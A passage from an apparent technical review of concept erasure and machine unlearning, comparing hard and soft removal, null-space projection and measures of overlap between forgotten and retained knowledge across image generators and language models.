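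The jump between 0.1 and 0.2 is surprising because d changes smoothly with γ and the gate doesn't depend on γ. The generator's later layers may respond abruptly to a gradual change in their input, which the linear derivation can't represent. This test used only one random seed, so the exact location of the jump is uncertain.

The choice of retained concepts also matters. When Upman and colleagues retained concepts closely related to Bruce Lee, the protected directions included much of what identified him, so erasure was weaker and the CLIP score rose to 22.9. The FID for Tom Cruise also rose, to 10.0, so protecting these concepts did not reduce the damage to images of Tom Cruise.

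In the Snoopy test, CARE removed more than AdaVD and did less damage on the main measures, so that comparison needs no adjustment for strength. But CARE did more damage to CLIP scores, a secondary measure. It lowered SpongeBob's score from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD hardly changed it, and lowered Mickey Mouse's from 26.5 to 23.9. When CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, however, SpongeBob's score was 27.2. Erasing more concepts shouldn't do less damage, so one of these results may be unreliable.

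In the joint erasure, CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did, so weaker removal may partly explain why it damaged other concepts less. Upman and colleagues didn't adjust the two methods to erase Mickey equally.

### Exact protection against a penalty

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, tested a different kind of hardness, which concerns how strictly the preserved concepts are protected. Their method forbids changes to these concepts with a null-space projection, as SPEED does, whereas Unified Concept Editing, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, only penalises them. Both their method and Unified Concept Editing give the erased concept the output of the same replacement, such as "sphere" for "golf ball".

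They erased ten objects, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion and used an image classifier to check what the edited model could still draw. For seven of the objects, the classifier's accuracy on the erased object was the same with both methods, either 0% or 4%. Averaged over those seven, accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 4.9 points with the penalty and 1.8 points with exact protection. Exact protection did less damage in all seven cases. The comparison is fairly well matched, although two models with zero accuracy can still differ in how much of the concept remains.

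The penalty method erased less on the other three objects. It left golf balls recognisable in 56% of images, for a reason unrelated to hard or soft protection. The standard code edits only the last word of a name, so it replaces "ball" but not "golf".

The results were similar on FLUX, a newer image generator. Averaged over the ten objects, the penalty left 23.9% accuracy on the erased object and lowered accuracy on the others by 2.2 points, while exact protection left 1.0% and lowered the others by 0.6 points. For five painters' styles on Stable Diffusion, the difference in damage was small, with 1.1 points for the penalty and 0.5 for exact protection.

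These results are compatible with the prediction that soft removal does less damage, because the hard rule here determines which retained directions the edit must leave alone, while the prediction concerns how much of a harmful direction to remove. Zhang and colleagues also compared exact protection with a soft version that weights erasure and preservation equally. A heavier penalty on changes to preserved concepts would bring the soft method closer to the hard one, and might have closed much of the gap.

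Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the damage that the penalty method does to overlapping concepts. Let c be the vector of the erased concept and p that of a preserved one, and let N be the sum of vvᵀ over all the concept vectors v. Then

change in the output for p ÷ change in the output for c = |cᵀN⁻¹p| / (cᵀN⁻¹c)

The damage is therefore at least λ times the change to the target whenever this ratio is at least λ. The formula needs N to have an inverse, which is impossible with ten concepts in a space of hundreds of dimensions unless the method adds a ridge term ρI. For one erased and one preserved concept, both of length 1 and separated by an angle θ, the ratio then works out as

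ρ|cos θ| / (ρ + sin²θ)

If cos θ is 0.8, the preserved concept's output changes 17% as much as the target's when ρ = 0.1, and 59% as much when ρ = 1. Without the ridge term the ratio is zero, because the two vectors point in different directions and the edit can satisfy both requirements exactly. Overlap causes damage here only because it makes exact protection require a larger change to the weights, which the ridge term discourages.

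Some damage still occurred under exact protection, because it covers only the listed vectors. In Stable Diffusion, a word's vector also depends on its position in the prompt and the words around it, so the vectors that reach the edited layers differ from those on the list. The damage was smaller on FLUX, where Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layers, before the model adds position information.

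With a long list of preserved concepts, the method can protect only their k strongest directions. Zhang and colleagues show that the change to any listed concept's output is then at most

‖Z‖ × σₖ₊₁

where ‖Z‖ measures the size of the weight change and σₖ₊₁ is the strength of the first unprotected direction. The bound resembles truncation bias in PCR, except that ‖Z‖ can be large when the target overlaps heavily with the protected directions. The edit can act only on the part of the target outside them, so if that part is a tenth of the target's length, the weights must change ten times as much as they would for a target entirely outside. Concepts that aren't on the list can then suffer more damage if they use the same unprotected directions.

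## Controlled experiments on overlap between forgotten and retained knowledge

The derivation predicts that performance on a retained task drops more when the task relies more on the directions that an edit removes. The comparisons so far support this only loosely. For example, dogs look more like cats than trucks do, but dogs and trucks also differ in many other ways that could affect the damage from forgetting cats. A better test would apply the same unlearning method to the same data and vary only how much the forgotten and retained knowledge overlap in the model.

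### Six models with different amounts of overlap

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the knowledge to remove. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the training text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed a separate group of adjacent topics, and all other articles formed the retain set.

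To control the overlap, they used selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues developed to confine a subject to a small part of a network. In each of the model's 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training on a biology article updated only the reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network would learn to work without it. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole network.

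Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved part after training, but Wybitul and colleagues left it in place because they only wanted to change how the model represents biology. They produced six models by using masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps.

They then checked whether masking had separated biology from the rest. They averaged each passage's final-layer representation over its words, scaled the result to length one, and compared the cloud of biology points with the cloud of retain points in three ways:

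- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the separation between the two.
- The maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' averages after a non-linear transformation.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other.

Overlap fell on all three measures as masking increased, with the largest drop between 40% and 60%. The retain set and the adjacent topics also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much, even though masking treats them alike.

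Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the model's loss on biology text, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training it on retain text. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on retain text while pushing all its weights away from their original values. RMU scrambles the model's activations on forget-set text. The table compares the models when their loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the probability of the correct next token had typically fallen by about a third.

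| Method | Retain cost in the most separated models | Cost to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times lower, within overlapping errors | Lower, within overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because the model trained without masking had the highest retain cost at every level of forgetting. RMU's retain costs were about a hundredth of those of weight divergence, so its factor of four compares two very small numbers. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the well-separated ones. The effect may be weak for weight divergence because that method never uses the biology text, so nothing in it directs its changes toward what biology shares with other topics.

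Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change overlap alone, since a different training procedure may also change other properties of a model. Most obviously, masking concentrates the model's biology knowledge in a few weights, so gradient ascent might do less damage simply because it can change those weights and leave the others alone. The experiment therefore shows that some effect of masking reduces the damage from unlearning, and the change in overlap is a likely candidate.

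The experiment also can't test the derivation's formula. Its six models fall into two clusters, one with up to 40% masking and one with 60% or more, so they provide little evidence on whether damage rises in proportion to the shared energy. None of the three methods deletes or scales down chosen directions, so the results don't help in choosing between hard and soft removal.

Earlier studies changed the data or the algorithm instead of the model. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), which introduced the variance entanglement score to measure overlap, split the same data into forget and retain sets with low, medium or high overlap. Every algorithm did worse with high overlap, but changing the split also changed which examples the model had to forget. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a term to the unlearning loss that pushes forget-set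 representations away from the rest. In one test, the overlap score fell from 92.2 to 11.1 and performance on retained data didn't suffer. That score describes the model after unlearning, so it is partly a result of the method and isn't evidence that low overlap beforehand prevents damage.

### Why gradient ascent damages similar examples

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derive exactly how much damage gradient ascent does in a simple case. A linear model has been fit to n examples by least squares, and the developer wants it to forget one of them, x_f. Gradient ascent raises the squared error on x_f by repeatedly adding a multiple of x_f to the weights, so the prediction for another example x_q changes in proportion to the inner product ⟨x_q, x_f⟩.

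Dolgova and Stich compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without x_f. After T steps of size η, the extra squared error on a retained example is

excess loss = ⟨x_q, x_f⟩² × σ² × [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1)/‖x_f‖²]²

where T is an exponent, σ² is the noise variance, and the terms left out shrink as 1/n. Suppose all examples have length 1, η is 0.05 and T is 10. The squared bracket is then about 2.5. A retained example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to x_f has an excess loss of about 2.1σ², one with a similarity of 0.3 has about 0.23σ², and one perpendicular to x_f has none. Dolgova and Stich call this pattern localized collateral forgetting.

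The formula has the same form as truncation bias, as a short calculation (original here) shows. Averaged over the retained examples, ⟨x_q, x_f⟩² equals ‖x_f‖² times their mean square along the direction of x_f. The average excess loss is therefore

(retained mean square along x_f) × (change in the coefficient along x_f)²

Dropping component j in PCR changes its coefficient from β_j to zero, so the squared truncation bias, λ_jβ_j², is also the component's variance times the squared change in its coefficient.

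However, the size of the change differs. Deleting a direction does no harm if the readout gives it zero weight, and the harm cannot exceed the energy that the task had there. In gradient ascent, the change depends on the model's error on x_f and the number of steps. It can harm predictions even along a direction that the readout had ignored, and it has no upper limit. With 20 steps instead of 10, the squared bracket in the example rises from 2.5 to about 33.

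Measured damage also depends on whether the comparison is with the original model or with one retrained without the forgotten data. The choice matters little here, because leaving out one example of many hardly changes a retrained model. It could matter a lot when a whole field of knowledge is removed. A model that had never seen hazardous biology would probably also be worse at some harmless biology. Dolgova and Stich's measure wouldn't count that loss as damage, because it uses the retrained model as the reference, but the side effect in the derivation would include it.

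Another of their results, closer to hard projection, concerns a linear classifier that unlearns by training on random labels for the forget set and true labels for the retain set. The classifier has more dimensions than examples. In the limit of very weak weight decay, it matches the retrained model on every retained training example.

The classifier doesn't match the retrained model on new inputs. Suppose a new input is the sum of a combination of retained examples and a combination of forgotten ones. The classifier's output contains only the retained part's contribution and lacks the contribution that the retrained model would get from the forgotten part. This truncation error depends on the readout as well as the overlap, and it is zero if the forgotten examples are perpendicular to the retained ones. Good results on the retain set therefore don't guarantee good results on related inputs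 outside it.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, measure overlap between gradients instead of representations. They ask how little a single small weight update can raise the retain loss if it must raise the forget loss by a given amount. With the gradients' lengths fixed, this minimum increase stays the same or grows as the dot product of the forget and retain gradients rises.

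Their condition for unavoidable damage depends on how much forgetting the update must achieve. Let q be the required increase in forget loss as a fraction of the largest increase possible in a step of that size. Rearranging their threshold shows that some damage is unavoidable if the cosine between the two gradients exceeds √(1 − q²), which is 0.87 at q = 0.5 and 0.44 at q = 0.9. More aggressive forgetting therefore makes damage unavoidable at lower overlap, much as hard and soft edits both cause large side effects near complete removal.

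Chen and colleagues' measure can miss damage because it uses a linear approximation to each loss. If a model already fits its retained data perfectly, the retain gradient is zero, so the measure indicates no conflict. The squared error in Dolgova and Stich's formula would still appear.

### Tests on image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in neural networks. They removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, using either gradient ascent or random labels. With both methods, accuracy fell most, relative to retraining, on the digits whose representations were closest to those of 9.

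They also trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and used several unlearning methods to make it forget half of the couch images. The other half stayed in the retain set. The table shows accuracy after each method, in percent.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
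| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 94.1 | 95.2 | 58.6 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images. It lost 25 points on the retained couches, though it did little harm on average. The couches are only about one in 200 of the retained images, so this drop lowers the average by little more than a tenth of a point.

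By contrast, fine-tuning on retained images, with no training against the forget set, lowered accuracy by 5.8 points overall and by only 4.5 points on retained couches. Damage therefore seems to concentrate near the forget set because of the attempt to remove it, as the theory suggests.

As a remedy, Dolgova and Stich propose a local teacher, a small network trained on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones. They use its predictions in place of random labels. Accuracy on test images of couches was still 6.6 points lower than with retraining, compared with 12 points lower when the teacher was trained on randomly chosen retained images.

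Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, went further by restoring lost directions. They used eight unlearning methods to remove a fifth of CIFAR-100 and compared the principal components of each unlearned model's representations with those of retrained models. Their discrepancy score measures how much of the retrained models' structure is missing, giving more weight to components with more variance. They then froze each model and trained a new linear classifier on its representations to recognise flower species.

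Retrained models reached 90.3% accuracy on the flowers. Influence unlearning had a discrepancy of 0.050 and reached 89.7%, while random labels had a discrepancy of 0.160 and reached only 75.5%. For SalUn, another of the eight methods, restoring the missing components recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding random components didn't. This is good evidence that losing particular directions causes damage that remains after refitting the readout.

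### Correlations in language models

In language models, the evidence is mostly correlational. *PreUnlearn* (2026) looked for ways to predict damage before unlearning starts. Comparisons between the forget set and the evaluation data, such as the similarity of their average representations, predicted damage better than properties of the forget set alone. The ranking of these predictors was stable across the algorithms tested, but the tests didn't include RMU or other methods that act on representations.

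In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that retained examples closer to the forget set changed more after unlearning, so they showed the model those examples most often during unlearning. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The amount forgotten barely changed, so weaker removal can't explain the gain. But the original model had scored 87.6, so most of the damage remained.

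In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tested removing single facts, such as a person's award, while retaining unrelated facts about the same person. They sorted the retained facts by how similar their representations were to those of the forgotten facts. After unlearning, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.85 in the least similar quarter (mean cosine 0.48) and 0.75 in the most similar quarter (mean cosine 0.61).

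This supports the prediction only weakly. Dahal and colleagues don't compare the quarters before unlearning, so the model may already have known the more similar facts less well. They also report an average of 0.852 over all retained facts for Llama-3-8B. If the quarters come from the same model, the middle two must average about 0.90, higher than the least similar quarter, so damage would not rise steadily with similarity.

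They had also chosen retained facts that were far from the forgotten ones in a graph of related facts, so strong overlap was rare. On another benchmark, RWKU, the neighbouring facts are more closely related to the targets, and Dahal and colleagues protected the model only by training it on general abilities. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 50.9% on the facts to forget, and fell further on their neighbours, from 90.7% to 57.7%.

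Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether well-connected facts survive unlearning better than isolated ones. They built graphs of the characters in Harry Potter and of US senators, linking names that appear together in the source texts. A prompt scores high if it mentions many names close to the central figures. Before unlearning, models recalled facts better when the prompt scored higher, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51.

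Unlearning by training the model to give generic answers weakened the correlation but left it positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other outputs, made it negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly.

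If this explanation is right, recall of retained facts that share those weights would also fall, but the study measured only recall of the facts to be forgotten. Shah and colleagues also reworded prompts to change their scores and found that recall moved in the direction each correlation implied. But adding names to a question may just provide clues. It is also puzzling that, under gradient ascent, recall before rewording was 37% for the high-scoring prompts and 13% for the low-scoring ones, because the negative correlation implies the opposite order.

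### What overlap measures leave out

Most of these studies measure overlap by comparing the model's representations of the forgotten and retained knowledge. In the derivation, the side effect also depends on the retained task's readout weights, which these measures do not include.

Suppose retained inputs vary equally along two directions and forget inputs vary only along the first. If a developer deletes the first direction, a retained task that depends only on the second is unaffected, while one that depends only on the first loses all its information. Any overlap measure computed only from the retained and forget inputs gives the same value for both tasks, because both use the same inputs.

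Something similar may have happened in the flower experiment. NegGrad+ had a slightly higher discrepancy than fine-tuning (0.144 against 0.139), but its accuracy was nearly five points higher. The discrepancy score weights missing components by their variance, and some high-variance components may be little use for recognising flowers.

The measures can also change when the side effect doesn't. If every biology passage had a large constant added along a third direction, the two clouds would move apart and all three of Wybitul and colleagues' measures would show less overlap. But the retained variance along the first two directions would stay the same, and deleting either would do as much damage as before. Wybitul and colleagues also measured overlap in the final layer, whereas RMU changed weights in three earlier layers.

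Different measures of overlap don't always give the same result. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared two ways of training image classifiers. The variance entanglement score gave no clear ranking, but a measure based on Wasserstein distance showed less overlap for one of them.

*SCOPE* (2026), a method for removing categories from a classifier, does take the readout into account. For each direction u, it computes ‖W_R u‖², where W_R is the readout for the retained categories. This is the squared change in their outputs when the representation moves one unit along u. Multiplying it by the retained variance along u gives the energy in the derivation. *SCOPE* proves that, when a quantity built from these terms is positive, no fixed linear edit, projection or not, can delete the unwanted categories without harming the others.

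The method avoids this limit with a gate that applies the edit only to inputs resembling the forget set. The side effects then depend on how often the gate opens for retained inputs. The distance between the two clouds is directly relevant here, because inputs are easier to distinguish when the clouds are well separated. If an edit treats every input alike, deleting a shared direction can ruin a retained task even when the clouds are far apart.

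## Language-model unlearning that protects retained directions

An edit can't damage a retained task through directions it leaves unchanged. Several recent methods for language models therefore use null-space projection, as SPEED does for image generators. The choice of retain data matters more for language models because the abilities to keep are too broad to list, whereas the developer of an image generator can list the concepts to preserve.

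### Null-space projection step by step

UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, inserts a square matrix after the feed-forward part of several middle layers. The matrix starts as the identity, so at first it has no effect, and unlearning adds an edit E to it. Five steps limit what E can do:

1. Run the retain set through the model and stack the layer's output vectors, one per token, as the columns of a matrix H_R.
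2. Compute the Gram matrix H_R H_Rᵀ. It resembles a covariance matrix, but it sums over tokens instead of averaging and doesn't subtract the mean.
3. Find its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue v_j is the total squared size of the retained representations along direction j.
4. Pick a cut-off γ and collect the eigenvectors with v_j below γ as the columns of a matrix W₂. The retain set hardly uses these directions, though it may use all of them a little.
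5. Form the projector N = W₂W₂ᵀ, which keeps a vector's components along those directions and deletes the rest. Then require E = EN, so that E acts only on what N keeps.

The total change to the retained representations then has a limit:

‖EH_R‖ ≤ √γ × ‖E‖

A lower cut-off tightens the limit but leaves fewer directions for the edit. The projector also restricts forgetting, because the change to the forget-set representations H_F is EH_F = ENH_F. Suppose the retain set has energies of 9 and 0.1 along two directions, the forget set has energies of 4 and 1, and γ is 1. The edit can act only on the second direction, so it cannot affect the 80% of the forget set's energy that lies along the first. If NH_F is zero, no permitted edit changes the forget-set representations.

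Null-space projection applies PCR's variance threshold to the edit, leaving the retain set's directions above the cut-off γ unchanged and allowing changes only below it. This makes it closer to PCR than a hard projection that deletes the forget set's main directions is. If the edit deleted everything below γ, the side effect on a retained task would be the sum of the task's energies a_j below γ, which is PCR's squared truncation bias. The surviving capability would be the sum of the harmful energies b_j above γ, which has no counterpart in PCR.

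Like PCR's threshold, the cut-off does not depend on the readout, so it does not protect a retained task that relies on a low-variance direction, such as the tenth component in Jacobson and Kwon's example.

Below the cut-off, UUE uses a soft rule. It pushes each forget-set representation towards the opposite of a target that would make the model more confident in its original answer, and a ridge penalty λ₁ limits the size of E. A simplified calculation, original here, gives the effect on one direction. If the target is close to the representation itself and the two data sets share the same axes, the edit multiplies component j by

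g_j = (λ₁ − f_j)/(λ₁ + f_j)

where f_j is the forget set's energy along that direction. A direction that the forget set doesn't use keeps its full size. One that it uses heavily ends up near −1, so the edit reverses the component instead of deleting it. The side effect there can reach four times the retained task's energy, compared with one times for deletion. UUE depends on that energy being tiny below the cut-off.

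### Results at different cut-offs

The cut-off experiment used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The model, Phi-1.5B, had learned about all 200 authors during fine-tuning and then had to forget two of them. The table shows how closely its answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a combined score for retained abilities.

| Cut-off γ | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Combined utility |
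|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.953 | 0.929 | 0.521 |
| 0.001 | 0.332 | 0.923 | 0.521 |
| 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.923 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.908 | 0.504 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.1 caused more damage and almost no extra forgetting. Truncation bias would produce this pattern, but the differences are small, and two invented authors are much easier to unlearn than a field of science.

Replacing the projector with the identity, which removes the protection, clearly lowered both retained scores and made forgetting worse. The experiments compare hard protection with no protection, but not with the soft penalty on ‖EH_R‖² that UUE's derivation starts from.

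Hazardous knowledge was harder to separate. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 64.5% to 37.0%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 60.8% to 48.7%. The projector protected the directions the model uses for Wikitext articles, and exam questions in biology or computing may depend on other directions. The MMLU evaluation also focused on topics close to the forgotten ones. Neither explains why the larger Yi-34B lost only 1.6 points on MMLU while its biosecurity accuracy fell by 30 points.

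UUE did better than RMU in these tests, but the comparison is hard to trust. RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by 18 points here, but by only one point when Li and colleagues applied it to the same model. The closer topics may explain some of the difference, and poor tuning of RMU could explain the rest.

### A hard projector with a ridge fit

In *Nullify*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations while the model reads a prompt. They multiply the representation of the prompt's last token by a fixed matrix M and add a multiple of the result to the representation of every prompt token, at ten layers. M should give zero for a question the model is meant to retain, and for one it is meant to forget, the average difference between the model's state after the memorised answer and its state after "I don't know".

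M is the product of two matrices. The first one applied is a projector P onto the directions that retained prompts use least. The null-space ratio p is the share of all directions that P keeps, and Zhai and colleagues set it to 0.75 by default. The second matrix comes from a ridge regression that predicts the desired displacement from the projected forget prompts. The method therefore applies soft shrinkage only within the directions that the hard projection keeps.

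On TOFU, with ten authors to forget, Zhai and colleagues varied both settings. Combined utility stayed between 0.613 and 0.625 as p rose from 0.40 to 0.90, so protecting only the top 10% of directions worked nearly as well as protecting the top 60%. This fits the usual reason for dropping low-variance components in PCR. Without the projector, combined utility was 0.01 at half the normal steering strength and only 0.36 at a much weaker strength.

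The ridge penalty had a larger effect, with utility rising from 0.556 to 0.628 as the penalty rose from 0.3 to 300. This part of the method is an ordinary regression with 200 forget prompts and about 3,000 free directions, so it has the usual estimation variance. With a small penalty, the fit can put large coefficients on directions in which the forget prompts barely vary, and these coefficients amplify any components the retained prompts have in those directions. A larger penalty reduces this amplification by shrinking the coefficients.

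Forget quality didn't follow a clear pattern as p changed. It was 0.79, 0.39, 0.97, 0.71 and 0.55 at ratios of 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. The score is a p-value from a test of whether the edited model's answers have the same distribution as those of a model that never saw the ten authors, so a small shift in the answers can change it a lot. Zhai and colleagues picked the steering strength that gave the best forget quality at each setting. The sweep shows that utility is insensitive to the cut-off, but it doesn't compare settings at equal forgetting. They didn't try a soft projector.

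### Is there room left next to the target?

Facts about invented authors have little in common with the rest of what a model knows. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* studies the harder case, in which the protected data closely match the hazardous data. If the benign questions use most of the space, an edit that avoids their directions may have too few directions left to remove the hazardous knowledge.

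*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces about 2,600 matched pairs of requests. In each pair, one request uses a concept, such as cybersecurity or social engineering, for harm, and the other uses it constructively. The unlearning method, OBU, computes the second-moment matrix of the model's activations on the benign requests. It protects the leading eigenvectors that together hold a share τ of the total energy and allows edits only in the remaining directions.

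OBU has two versions. Projected LoRA trains a small add-on to raise the model's loss on hazardous cybersecurity text, and the add-on receives only the unprotected part of each activation. The closed-form version needs no training. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W − W P_f P⊥

where P⊥ deletes the protected benign directions and P_f projects onto the main directions of the hazardous text. This is a hard deletion inside a hard limit. Both versions edit the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers, in four models with three or four billion parameters.

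Protecting the directions that benign requests use seemed to leave many dimensions free to edit. With 500 benign requests, protecting 90%, 95% and 99% of the energy in the middle and later layers left on average 86%, 73% and 41% of the dimensions free. In the matrices that OBU edits, protecting 95% left 92% free, but that measurement used only 100 requests, while the edit itself used 2,076. The protected share grows with the sample, and in the middle and later layers it rose from 4% of the dimensions with ten requests to 27% with 500.

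Counting dimensions also overstates how much unlearning can remove without touching the protected directions. The free directions may make up 92% of the space, but they hold only 5% of the benign energy. If the hazardous requests used each direction as much as the benign ones do, deleting every free direction would remove only 5% of their energy too. The amount that can be removed depends on how much hazardous energy lies outside the protected directions, which the number of free dimensions doesn't determine.

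The test scores suggest that there wasn't much. The table gives the closed-form version's accuracy, in percent, on two of the models.

| Model | Energy protected | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-3B | No edit | 38.4 | 52.4 |
| | 90% | 28.7 | 35.0 |
| | 95% | 31.5 | 41.1 |
| | 99% | 36.0 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | No edit | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| | 90% | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| | 95% | 39.1 | 54.6 |
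| | 99% | 40.1 | 56.5 |

Guessing gives 25% on both tests, so it is fairer to compare losses as shares of the accuracy above that level. With 90% of the energy protected, Granite lost 72% of its above-chance accuracy on hazardous questions and 63% on general ones. With 99% protected, it lost 18% and 16%. The stricter cut-off weakened the edit without making it much more selective. The edit was somewhat more selective on Gemma, which lost 38% and 23% at the loosest cut-off.

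Projected LoRA changed behaviour more than knowledge. With 95% of the energy protected, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.9% of the harmful requests instead of 22.5%, and it still complied with every benign one. But its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused requests, either before or after the edit.

A control run, on Qwen only, trained the same add-on without the projector. Its cybersecurity accuracy fell slightly further, to 47.3%, so the projector may have slightly reduced forgetting. The control has no MMLU score, so we can't tell how much damage the projector prevented. OBU has no soft version. A natural one would penalise changes along each benign direction in proportion to that direction's energy, so the edit could still change a shared direction if it was prominent enough in the hazardous text.

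### Two ways to choose what to delete

The methods so far are mainly ways of choosing what to protect. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, Dey and colleagues, 2025) presents ProFS, a way of finding the directions to delete to reduce toxic language. Uppaal and colleagues take pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and subtract the non-toxic representation from the toxic one, which cancels much of what the two share. They then remove the component along the average non-toxic representation, find the directions in which the remaining differences are largest, and project the top few out of the weights, two for GPT-2 and ten for larger models.

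With 500 pairs, the toxicity score of GPT-2's output fell from 48.0 to 26.8, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5. On Mistral-7B, toxicity fell from 42.5 to 30.4, and average accuracy on seven general tasks fell only from 64.2% to 63.6%.

When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the second subtraction, GPT-2's perplexity rose to 94.9 and its output became nonsense. The average representation carries information about common words, and without the subtraction it is almost identical to the strongest direction in the differences, so the edit deletes it. Protecting this one direction prevented most of the damage, which is some of the clearest evidence from a language model that damage depends on which directions an edit removes. However, the two edits weren't equally strong, since toxicity also fell further without the subtraction, to 9.9.

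Toxicity suits hard projection because a few directions account for most of the difference between toxic and non-toxic text. But the third and fourth directions in GPT-2 mostly reflected topics such as politics, which is a reason to stop at two. Uppaal and colleagues chose the number of directions by cross-validation and didn't try shrinking the later directions instead.

ReGLU, from Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, uses both data sets to choose directions. It takes the leading eigenvectors of

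(1 − β)Σ_F − βΣ_R

where Σ_F and Σ_R are the second-moment matrices of the forget and retain sets, and β sets the weight on retention. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a direction in which the forget set's energy, times (1 − β)/β, exceeds the retain set's. This matches the best hard rule in the derivation above, which drops a direction when a_j is less than κb_j, with κ = (1 − β)/β and the readout left out. ReGLU ranks directions by the difference, however, so it can prefer one that both sets use heavily to a weaker one that only the forget set uses.

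ReGLU uses these directions to initialize a small trainable add-on rather than deleting them. Training then raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, while a penalty discourages the add-on from writing into the retain set's 128 strongest directions. The cut-off at 128 is hard, but the protection is soft because the add-on can still overlap with those directions if that increases forgetting enough.

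Xiao and colleagues compared versions of the method on Zephyr-7B and accepted only models that kept at least 95% of their original MMLU accuracy. This holds the side effect roughly constant, which few of these comparisons do. The original model averaged 54.6% on WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. Plain training lowered this to 47.7%, the eigenvector start to 39.9%, the soft penalty to 40.4%, and the two together to 35.1%. The full method has more settings than plain training, so tuning it gave more chances to find a good result. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare the penalty with an exact projection, so the experiment supports soft protection over no protection but doesn't show whether it is better than hard protection.

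Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, use a soft penalty in the opposite way, to keep weight changes inside directions linked to the forget set. They choose these directions partly by the ratio of forget to retain activity, which is closer to the ratio in the derivation than ReGLU's difference is. But confining the changes this way puts more of them into any chosen direction that still serves both sets.

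### What broad benchmarks miss

Most of these studies measure side effects with MMLU or a similar average, which can hide serious damage near the forgotten topic. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 25-point drop in one lowers an equally weighted average by only 0.44 points. The 95% rule that Xiao and colleagues used allows Zephyr's average to fall by about three points, so the model would still qualify if six subjects each lost 25 points. Such losses occur under RMU, where virology scores fell sharply while the average fell by one point.

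Averages can also hide damage when gains elsewhere offset it. Nullify's combined utility on TOFU stayed at 0.62 after the edit, but the model's probability for correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Small gains on questions about real authors offset that drop. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the match with correct answers about retained authors fell from 1.00 to 0.80, while combined utility fell only from 0.60 to 0.57.

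OBU's matched benign requests are much closer to the target, but the score only measures whether the model complies, so a model that answered every benign question wrongly would get a perfect score. Granite complied with 99.8% of these requests after Projected LoRA had lowered its MMLU accuracy from 52.4% to 32.3%.

Kale and Harris also compared the content of the answers. They fine-tuned models on both halves of each pair and then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. Gradient ascent, with continued training on the benign half, lowered the match between Qwen-2.5-3B's answers and the harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12. The match on benign questions fell from 0.70 to 0.09, below the 0.18 for a model never trained on the answers. The score measures shared wording, so correct answers in different words would also lower it, but the forgetting was hardly selective. None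 of the four methods used a null-space projection, so it is still unclear whether protecting the benign directions would have kept the benign answers correct.

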